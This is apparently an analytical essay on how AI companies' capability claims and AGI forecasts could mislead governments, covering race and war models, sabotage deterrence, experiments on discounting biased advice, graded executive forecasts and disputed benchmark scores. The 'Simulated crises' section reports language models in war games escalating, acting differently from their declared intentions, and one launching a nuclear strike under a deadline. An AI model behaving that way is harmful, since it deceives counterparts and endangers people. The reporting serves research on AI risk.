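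In the two-state model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing because it makes the trailing state desperate and the leading state self-confident. Moderate uncertainty makes a mutual pause rational under a wider range of conditions, because neither state is sure that racing could succeed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave this way. Participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, where the unsafe option was faster but built up a risk to the player who took it. Unsafe choices followed the state of the race, and neither the maximum risk, which was set at three different levels, nor the players' attitudes to risk explained them. If officials are similar, their beliefs about their position in the race, which company claims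 distort, matter more than their beliefs about the danger. But the players risked only their own payoffs, and the experiment measured the effect of the race itself, not of an interested party's account of it.

### Attacking before the rival grows stronger

Spirals and races explain why states arm, but not why they fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the losses that war causes on both sides, which mean there should always be a settlement that both would prefer. If states A and B dispute something worth 100, A would win a war half the time, and each side would lose 10 by fighting whoever won, then both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 40 and 60.

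Private information can prevent that settlement. If A's government thinks it would win 70% of the time and B's thinks A would win 40%, A will insist on at least 60 and B will give up at most 50. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two governments can't simply tell each other what they know, because each gains by exaggerating its strength and both know this.

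If B believes the boasts of A's companies about the AI they have already built, B becomes more willing to give way, because it expects to lose a war. War becomes more likely when A's government believes its own companies and demands more than B will concede.

Boasts about the future have a different effect. Fearon's other main cause of war is a shift in power between states that cannot make binding promises. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. The rival would have a 40% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would reduce the other state's payoff by 2. For the other state, attacking now is worth 60% of 10, minus 2, or 4.

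If the state waits, it can get at most 1 this year, and only if the rival concedes everything. From next year, in Fearon's model, the stronger rival leaves the state just enough to keep it from fighting. If the rival's chance of winning rises to 45%, that is 0.35 a year, and waiting is worth 4.15 in total. If the chance rises to 70%, the state gets only 0.1 a year, and waiting is worth 1.9. The state therefore keeps the peace if it expects a rise to 45% and attacks if it expects 70%, with the switch at about 47%. It attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept later, rather than a later invasion.

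Fearon assumes that both governments agree on how power is shifting. With an inflated forecast, only one of them would expect a shift, which seems worse. A state that really is rising can concede something now or limit its new strength to avoid being attacked, but a state that isn't rising sees no reason to concede and has no new strength to limit. It can deny the forecast, but its rival has little reason to believe the denial, because a rising state might say the same thing. In July 1914, Russian officials truthfully warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the warnings had little effect because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff.

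The same arithmetic also shows why a war over AI is unlikely. If the state's losses from fighting exceeded 5, half the value of holding everything forever, attacking would never be worthwhile with these numbers, however fast the rival was rising. The losses from a nuclear war would be far greater. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over what looks like harmless activity, and they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They make an exception for a case where one side's leading AI was clearly improving itself quickly, which might frighten a government as much as Soviet missiles in Cuba did in 1962. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, however, argues that the inability to make binding promises creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state reaches superintelligence.

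### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage is a smaller step than war, so a lower estimate of a rival's AI progress can justify it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. The expectation that rivals would disable its project should stop a state from seeking dominance through AI.

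Deterrence by sabotage responds to an estimate of what a rival's laboratory is about to achieve, whereas nuclear deterrence responds to an event that is hard to mistake. If only one announcement in seven is true, as in the earlier example, a government that sabotaged every company claiming the capability would hit one without it about six times in seven. If states without a dangerous project get attacked anyway, they gain nothing from restraint, while a state that keeps a real project quiet escapes attack.

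Sabotage also might not work. Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme, and that bombing data centres is extremely dangerous because the two leading countries have nuclear weapons. They cite sceptics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote the 2025 reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

### Why hype alone may not be enough

Leaders rarely act on one source, and a single announcement by a company known to exaggerate should move an estimate very little. It changes a decision only when the estimate was already near the threshold for action or when analysts count the same claim several times. Hype is therefore more likely to contribute to a decision to race or attack than to be its sole cause.

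Races also have causes that a better estimate wouldn't remove. In both race models, enmity raises the risk of disaster even when every state knows the truth. Some exaggeration is also domestic. Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying behind the story of a race with China comes from the American technology industry, and they compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information inflated foreign threats.

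Hype may even deter a rival from racing, because a state that believes it is hopelessly behind may give up, which is less dangerous than a close race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say he hoped the United States would see no point in competing. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the bluff failed because the Soviets never proved their claims, so the Americans thought the Soviets might be ahead but were not sure they were out of reach. Company announcements about unreleased models leave a rival with the same doubt about how far behind it is.

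Even if hype leads to an arms race, the race may not lead to war. The studies that Emery-Xu and colleagues review disagree about whether the two are linked. Early work found that rapid arming was associated with war, while a 1997 study found this for most arms races but not for nuclear build-ups.

### Simulated crises

No one can test these arguments on real governments, so some researchers simulate crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn both sides moved at once, choosing from about 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Each model declared an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had declared. Sometimes an accident made an action more aggressive than the player had intended,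 and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. The models behaved very differently under deadlines. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won three-quarters of those with a time limit. Payne describes one model that seemed passive until it faced defeat by a fixed date, when it became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack. A forecast that a rival will have AGI by a certain year gives a government something like a deadline.

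But these players were language models. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to language models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario easily swayed them. Even the experts were only in an exercise, where they did not risk losing a country or have to argue with other agencies. Payne varied the stakes and the deadlines but did not test what happens when one side has an exaggerated report of the other's technology.

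## Experiments on how people discount interested sources

The worked examples so far assume an analyst who weighs evidence correctly once given the right numbers. Experimenters have tested how close real people come to this by paying volunteers to judge information from someone who gains by misleading them, then comparing the judgements with the true answer. Most of the volunteers are students and the sums are small, but analysts of a foreign AI programme are harder to score because the true answer often stays secret.

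### Speakers who gain by exaggerating

In a standard cheap-talk game, a sender sees a hidden number and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver earns most by matching the hidden number, but the sender earns most when the receiver picks a somewhat higher one. Crawford and Sobel's model predicts that messages will reveal only the range in which the hidden number lies.

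Cai and Wang (2006) tested the prediction in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. Senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied more on their messages, than the model allows even in its most informative outcome. Yet both sides earned, on average, very nearly what the model predicts. The extra trust doesn't seem to have reduced the receivers' earnings much, because the senders lied less than they could have.

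*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of such experiments. Messages carry less information as the players' interests diverge, which fits the theory, but the experiments give little or no support for the predicted bands. Senders instead exaggerate naively by adding an amount to the hidden number, so that a 3 might become a 5. A receiver who notices can subtract that amount and recover more of the truth than the theory allows. This pattern is unstable because senders would do better to add more once receivers subtract.

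If an executive exaggerated the way these senders did, a foreign analyst could still get usable information from the claims. Each claim would be too high, but the change from one year to the next would be roughly right if the executive's motive to exaggerate stayed the same.

How much people trust may also depend on how hard the game is to think through. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had Taiwanese subjects play a version with five possible hidden numbers and a simpler one with three. Messages were again more informative than theory predicts, but play in the simpler version came closer to the theory. Hsieh and Wang could also sort players by how many steps ahead they reasoned. At the lowest step, a sender tells the truth and a receiver believes it. At each later step, a player exploits or allows for the behavior at the step before.

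### When the speaker leaves something out

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested Grossman and Milgrom's prediction that listeners will treat silence as bad news. In a simple game, senders could disclose or withhold private information. They disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, at least until they had repeated feedback.

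In the earlier example, a reader who overlooked the missing test result would stay at 14%, which is at least seven times too high. Only frequent feedback would correct this habit. An analyst who follows released models gets some feedback because outsiders soon test them, but one who follows a rival's internal systems may wait years to learn what went unreported.

### Warning people about a motive

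Most readers already know that an AI company wants to impress them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that warnings about a source's interests, though meant as a safeguard, can backfire. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the details.

The experimenters recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and assigned each one to be an advisor or an estimator. In each of six rounds, advisors examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. Each estimator received one suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote down an estimate. Estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisors also earned more when their estimator was accurate, while others earned more when their estimator guessed too high. When advisors were paid for high guesses, some estimators saw a note in large bold type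 disclosing this and others saw no note.

| Average per jar (true average $18.16) | Advisor gains from accuracy | Advisor gains from high guesses, no warning | Advisor gains from high guesses, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
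| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

The warning made the advice worse. Advisors' suggestions rose by $4, but warned estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestion than unwarned ones. Cain offers two reasons. Advisors may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect, and a warning may ease their consciences because the estimator can no longer complain of being misled. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments.

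The rise in estimators' error was statistically significant, but their extra discounting was not, and the fall in their pay was borderline. Participants tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their estimates closer to the true value. This is why the warned group's average estimate was almost exactly right even though its individual estimates were the furthest off.

A second experiment addressed the undervaluing by having 261 people estimate the sale prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh, using detailed information about each. Each estimator kept the same advisor throughout, which gave advisors a reputation to protect, and advisors had to write out any disclosure by hand. Their suggestions averaged about $204,000 when they gained from accuracy, $236,000 when they had a hidden reason to inflate, and $255,000 when they had to disclose that reason. This time disclosure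 led estimators to discount the advice significantly, which tended to bring them closer to the true price. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure had similar effects on earnings.

AI companies might also raise their claims as investors grow more sceptical, and a foreign analyst who still applied last year's discount would then estimate too high.

Readers may find it hard to ignore a number even when they know it is worthless. In an experiment described in the dissertation, Cain and Moore gave 112 students a suggested figure for the population of the United States that was either 50% too high or 50% too low. They told some students that the figure came from a person trying to push their answers up, or down, and told others that it was random. A fourth group got a vague notice like those that brokerage firms print. The suggested figures strongly affected the students' answers, an effect psychologists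 call anchoring, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. An analyst who reads "two years to AGI" and resolves to disregard it may still settle on a date closer to two years than they would otherwise have chosen.

Researchers disagree about how far these results extend beyond the laboratory. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment with advisors who had a reputation to maintain, and concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Cain's dissertation cites research suggesting that biased advice more often comes from motives the advisor doesn't notice. A sincere but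 self-serving forecast of AGI fits that description, so an analyst who looks only for deceit will miss the bias.

### Hearing one source several times

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people count repeated information twice, the error behind circular reporting. Their 234 participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, produced equally reliable estimates. Some participants saw all four estimates. Others saw A's estimate and three reports, each averaging A's estimate with that of a different computer.

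In one task the true number was 10 and the computers gave 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. People in the other condition saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where the last three figures were each the average of computer A's 12 and another computer's figure. They had enough information to work out the original figures, but anyone who simply averaged the four numbers got 9.88, which gave A's figure too much weight. In this task the error brings the estimate closer to the true number, but across many tasks it moves estimates too far towards whatever A reports. The median estimate was 8 for people who saw the independent figures and 9.1 for people who saw the mixed ones.

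Estimates differed significantly in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks. In the baseline sessions, the error cost participants almost half of what they could expect to earn beyond their attendance fee. The experimenters had not hidden the structure from them, and participants had to calculate sample reports correctly before they could begin. Tripling the pay made them work longer but did not reduce the error.

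Most students either corrected for the repetition or missed it almost entirely. If analysts divide the same way, most of those given the five reports in the earlier example would end up near either 14% or 46%. An office that averaged their estimates would then report a number in between that few of its staff believed.

Simplifying the problem to two computers and one intermediary essentially eliminated the error. Some of it returned when Enke and Zimmermann added more intermediaries but kept the arithmetic the same, so a larger number of reports can mislead even if they are no harder to analyse. Having participants work with both the independent and the mixed figures drew their attention to the difference, and the vast majority then gave rational answers. For an analyst, the equivalent is to write down where each report got its information before deciding what the reports imply.

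Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people overvalue moderately or strongly correlated signals but undervalue weakly correlated ones. An article that quotes a company's announcement and adds the reporter's own tests deserves some extra weight, but a reader wary of repetition could give it too little.

### Small and large investors

Outside the laboratory, the closest parallel to company hype may be the advice of brokers' analysts, who rate shares on a scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Favourable ratings generate trading commissions and keep company managers willing to talk to the analysts. "Affiliated" analysts have a further motive, because their firm also helps the rated company sell its shares or bonds. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, found that fewer than one rating in twenty was a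 "sell" or "strong sell".

"Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?" (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) matched about 174,000 analysts' stock ratings from 1993 to 2002 with trades on the New York Stock Exchange, treating trades below $20,000 as those of individuals and trades above $50,000 as those of institutions. Large traders behaved as if the ratings were too high. They sold after a "hold", did not react unusually to a "buy", and bought after a "strong buy" only if the analyst was unaffiliated. Small traders took the ratings literally. They bought after a "buy", did nothing after a "hold", and did not distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Portfolios that followed the ratings literally did worse than the market over every period studied.

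Affiliation takes some effort to discover, which might explain part of the difference. But brokers that never handle share or bond sales are easy to identify, and small traders didn't respond more to their advice. Competition among analysts didn't prevent inflated ratings either, although Deck and Tracy's conclusion might suggest it would. The more analysts covered a share, the more inflated the affiliated ratings were.

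The study measures trades, not beliefs, and the size of a trade is only a rough guide to who made it. Institutions may also have known things about the companies that individuals didn't, so some of what looks like discounting may have been better information. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if experience teaches people to discount. Malmendier and Shanthikumar also cite research by Jegadeesh and colleagues that found changes in a rating informative even though its level was not. The same may be true of AI companies' claims, as the behavior of the senders who added an amount to the hidden number also suggests.

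### From students to analysts

No one seems to have published an experiment that measures how much officials or the public discount AI companies' claims about their models. Any lesson for intelligence analysts is therefore an analogy from experiments on other interested sources.

Analysts have some advantages over the students. They specialise, as institutional investors do, and can take days over a report. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, people with better school grades and reasoning scores made the error less often, so agencies that recruit for these skills may employ fewer people prone to it. But institutional investors also get frequent feedback, and those who keep trusting inflated ratings lose clients. An analyst's mistake about a foreign laboratory may go undiscovered for years, and the agency doesn't go out of business because of it.

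Expertise alone may not be enough to discount an interested source. Cain's dissertation cites a study by Northcraft and Neale in which changing a property's listing price consistently shifted the valuations of professional estate agents, who are supposed to rely on its size, condition and location. Trying harder doesn't seem to be a remedy either, since tripled pay didn't help the students in Bonn.

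Working in teams could help. If half of all analysts noticed that several reports shared an origin, 15 out of 16 randomly formed teams of four would include at least one who did, although that person would still have to persuade the others. But teamwork can also make opinions less independent. Enke and Zimmermann compare their design to asking the opinions of several friends who have all spoken to the same acquaintance. Agencies that have read the same press release and discussed it with one another are in much the same position, so their agreement adds little to the evidence in the press release.

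## Executives' AGI forecasts compared with events

Executives' dated predictions about AI are unusual among company claims because anyone can check them once the date has passed. An analyst who knows how an executive's earlier forecasts turned out can better judge the next one. Checking a forecast requires its original wording, a due date and an outcome that people agree on, but the best-known forecasts often lack at least one.

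### What executives predicted and what happened

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public record of 12 prominent predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had graded five, one as a hit and four as misses. Three of the misses came from heads of AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. The ledger relies on other AI models to check its verdicts, so its grades are only tentative evidence.

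The table combines the ledger's entries with other statements by the same executives. Words in quotation marks are the speaker's own, and the rest are summaries from the ledger or from reporters.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Company's business at the time | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" | Promoting new reasoning models | No date | Unscorable |
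| Altman, same post | AI agents "may" start to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" | Same | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Selling models that write code | June to September 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei, same talk | AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | Same | March 2026 | Missed, even at Anthropic |
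| Amodei, same talk | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields" | Same | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | Selling the Grok models | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger, but there is no agreed test |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | AI passes every human test | Selling AI chips | 2029 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, 2025 | AGI in 5 to 10 years | Developing the Gemini models | 2030 to 2035 | Open, and unscorable without a definition |
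| Altman, August 2026 | An internal system that OpenAI would call AGI | Preparing to launch its Astra model | End of 2026 | Open, and only OpenAI can score it |
| Altman, December 2026 | What people expect AI to do will have "totally changed" | Expanding a sales partnership with Amazon's cloud business | End of 2027 | Unscorable |

Altman made the first two statements in a blog post called "Reflections". VentureBeat (2025) pointed out that he gave no date for AGI there. His next sentence was about agents in 2025, and TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) applied that date to AGI. Anyone who used that headline to judge Altman's accuracy would record a failed forecast that he had not made.

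According to Fortune (2025), some fans took teasers posted by OpenAI employees as a sign that the company already had AGI, and two weeks after the blog post Altman told them to lower their expectations. This fits Crawford and Sobel's model of a speaker who wants to exaggerate only a little.

Altman's forecast about agents was hedged with "may", but it had a date. His own recollection partly supports the ledger's verdict. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he said at Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2026 that, at the start of that year, models were helping with some coding but people did not yet commonly use them to build entire applications. By his account, the big change came in 2026 rather than 2025.

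On 10 March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, while programmers would still decide what to build and how (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant. That week Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced" and omitted the words "I think".

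Amodei's forecast failed even if "the code" means only Anthropic's own. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, 14 months after Amodei spoke. If the share had passed 90%, Anthropic would presumably have said so. It also said that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. If these figures are right, Amodei correctly foresaw a very steep rise but was wrong about how fast it would come. He was further off if he meant all the code in the world.

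Dario Amodei had both a motive to exaggerate and information that outsiders lacked. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from companies that built its models into their own products. Its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. His forecast that AI would soon write most code helped to sell those models, but he could also see how quickly customers were buying them.

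### Forecasts that outsiders cannot score

TIME notes that AGI has no universally accepted definition. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while VentureBeat quotes the company's looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that reasoned better than most people but could not do most paid work might count as AGI under the second description but not the first.

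According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, Altman told TIME that he expected to have an internal system the company would call AGI by the end of 2026. Outsiders can't test an internal system, and OpenAI decides what to call it, so the company could fulfil the forecast by announcing AGI. OpenAI also had investors to consider. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), it had filed confidentially in June for an initial public offering (IPO), although Altman later signalled that the IPO would not go ahead.

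*OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* describes a livestream at which Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, set a goal of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the goal. The security news site Help Net Security added that people had still had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. The forecast counts as met, but OpenAI chose the target and measured the result itself.

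Amodei's longer forecast is easier to check because he described what the models would do. They would perform any remote work that people do on a computer, including tasks that take days, weeks or months. He was "70 or 80 percent" confident and said that people might laugh at him for ten years if progress stopped. Well-calibrated forecasts made with that confidence should fail two or three times in ten, so a single failure would not show that he had exaggerated.

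Anthropic's IPO prospectus describes the same future, but in a document that investors can sue over if it misleads them. It defines "Powerful AI" as technology that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and places this on the horizon without a date, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that these risks include recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, and that the company says AI can't yet do this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, interprets the same capability as the core of the business plan, because Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic still based its pitch on something that doesn't exist yet, but its legal liability is a reason to give the prospectus more weight than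 a remark on stage.

### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft

For several years OpenAI had a direct financial interest in what counted as AGI. Microsoft invested in the company in 2019 and received rights to its technology and later a share of its revenue, but it would lose some of these benefits if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the successive versions of this clause, and Microsoft (2025) details the October 2025 terms.

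| Date of the terms | How the parties would know that AGI existed | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The announcement gave no test beyond OpenAI's charter | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights, which covered only "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023 | OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total | Same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declared it and an independent expert panel agreed | Microsoft's share of revenue and its exclusive rights would end, but it would keep a licence to models and products through 2032 |
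| April 2026 | No test needed | Nothing: revenue payments run through 2030 in any case, up to a cap |

Willison takes the 2023 terms from a report by the technology publication The Information, which cited documents OpenAI had given investors. Under those terms, a system had to earn enough to count as AGI, however capable it was, and a moderately capable one could qualify.

According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of the revenue that their agreement covered. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could have ended the arrangement by declaring AGI and persuading the panel. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare early and Microsoft a reason to object. A foreign analyst who didn't know about the contract might have taken a declaration as evidence of a technical breakthrough when it was partly a move in a commercial dispute.

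The April 2026 terms removed OpenAI's contractual incentive to declare AGI. Microsoft announced that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the clause is dead. The earlier terms had also made a false declaration risky, since an expert panel would have examined it and Microsoft, with billions of dollars at stake, had strong reason to dispute it. When Altman spoke to TIME four months later, the published Microsoft terms no longer gave OpenAI any benefit for claiming AGI or subjected the claim to scrutiny.

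Another contract may still tie payment to AGI. PYMNTS's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment Could Hinge on AGI* relays a February 2026 report that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI at first, and that the remaining $35 billion could depend on a stock-market listing or on AGI. GeekWire found that Amazon's filing redacts the milestone that could require the company to pay the rest, so outsiders can't tell whether it is AGI. If it is, Altman has a strong financial reason to expect AGI soon.

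### Forecasters with less to sell

The only correct forecast in AI Forecast Ledger came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI, who was not selling a model. He expected fast progress and had bet another researcher, Paul Christiano, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold.

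Forecasters with no product to sell can also be wrong. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice about training, but it does not show whether software reads scans better than people do. Whether the forecast counts as a hit or a miss can therefore depend on which of the two claims a grader tests.

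Groups of forecasters have also been wrong, some in the opposite direction from executives. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. An analyst who relied on that panel instead of Altman would probably have underestimated progress rather than overestimated it.

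Some independent forecasts are close to the executives'. The ledger lists a 2028 date for "weakly general" AI from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The ledger also rates a forecast of a superhuman AI programmer by 2027 as on track. That milestone is central to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. The group later published a review of the scenario's first year, which found that measured progress had run somewhat behind the scenario. Readers can use that result to adjust the group's next forecast.

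### How far executives lean towards early dates

In all four of the executives' missed forecasts in the table, the predicted event had not happened by the due date. This suggests that the executives tend to set dates too early, and Amodei's forecast about code gives a rough idea of by how much. He allowed at most six months for the rise to 90%, but Anthropic was apparently still short of that after 14 months. His forecast was therefore at least eight months too early, and the rise was taking more than 2.3 times as long as he had allowed.

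Those two measures lead to very different corrections. He forecast Nobel-level models between March 2027 and March 2029. Adding eight months moves that range to late 2027 through late 2029, while multiplying his two to four years by 2.3 moves it to late 2029 through mid-2034. A government preparing for a rival's powerful AI would plan quite differently for those two ranges, and one missed forecast isn't enough to tell which correction is right.

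Amodei judges his own record more favorably. In a later interview with the podcaster Patel, he said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", though he was not sure he would have predicted the specific direction of code. An error of that size matters little in a forecast for the end of the decade, but it is longer than the whole period covered by a forecast of three to six months.

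The table is a weak basis for ranking the executives, because none has more than two settled forecasts and Hassabis and Musk may have meant different things. Musk gave the earliest date for AI that surpasses people, and he missed it. Hassabis gave the latest, so his forecast can't be judged a miss until 2035. A theory based on motive would predict this order, because Google can pay for DeepMind out of its other businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors.

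Motives other than sales could lead executives to forecast early dates. Amodei told Big Technology that he wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI systems grew more powerful. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he cited the same rapid progress to defend American controls on chip exports to China. If he overstates how soon powerful AI will arrive, concern about China or safety might explain it as well as Anthropic's revenue does.

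The sample is biased towards failed forecasts. Those with the shortest deadlines are settled first, so it includes the boldest forecasts and leaves out longer-term ones that may yet come true. Some evidence already favours the longer-term ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with Claude's help. It quotes Ars Technica's judgement that the proof "seems to be solid" and lists the news as relevant to Huang's forecast for 2029. The claim came from an AI company, but other mathematicians can check the proof.

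The ledger is also meant to record the "loudest" predictions, and modest forecasts that come true rarely make news. Amodei said in his 2025 talk that he and his colleagues had predicted in 2019 that AI models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code within about five years. Both happened, and Anthropic alone had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. If someone wrote that prediction down in 2019, it belongs on the list as a hit. But the evidence here is Amodei's own memory, and people tend to remember the forecasts they got right.

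Four misses would be weak evidence of bias even in a fair sample. Amodei made two of the missed forecasts in one talk about the same trend, so the four amount to about three independent tests. Executives who were right about half the time would miss three in a row about one time in eight, and those who were right 63% of the time would do so about one time in twenty. To measure the bias properly, a researcher would have to collect every dated forecast in each executive's speeches, interviews and investor calls, and set the scoring rules before looking at the results.

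## Benchmark scores and product demonstrations under audit

Analysts may have to wait years to check a forecast. They can check a benchmark score much sooner, because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models and the company says it has already run the test. In the best-documented disputes over scores, the company did get the number it published, but the number misled people because of how the company ran the test, which result it chose or what the test measured.

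### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, much as game results do for chess players. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 private versions, academic laboratories tested none, and Meta tested 27 just before releasing its Llama 4 models.

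Trying many versions raises the published rating even if all of them are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high through luck alone. A company's versions also differ, which adds to the gain. Two versions of a larger model, both strong candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097.

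Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on Chatbot Arena, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing those models too rarely. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper. The result of the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on who is right in that dispute, though the experiment involved only one pair.

Meta announced in April 2025 that Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1,417, second on the site. That rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", and the version people could download ranked 32nd when the site later tested it. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the scores, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

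### Settings that customers don't get

In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions of which other models solved less than 2%. Business Ghana quotes OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, as saying that o3 achieved this "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model do far more computing per question than usual. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the version available to customers scored about 10% in a test published on 18 April 2025 by Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark.

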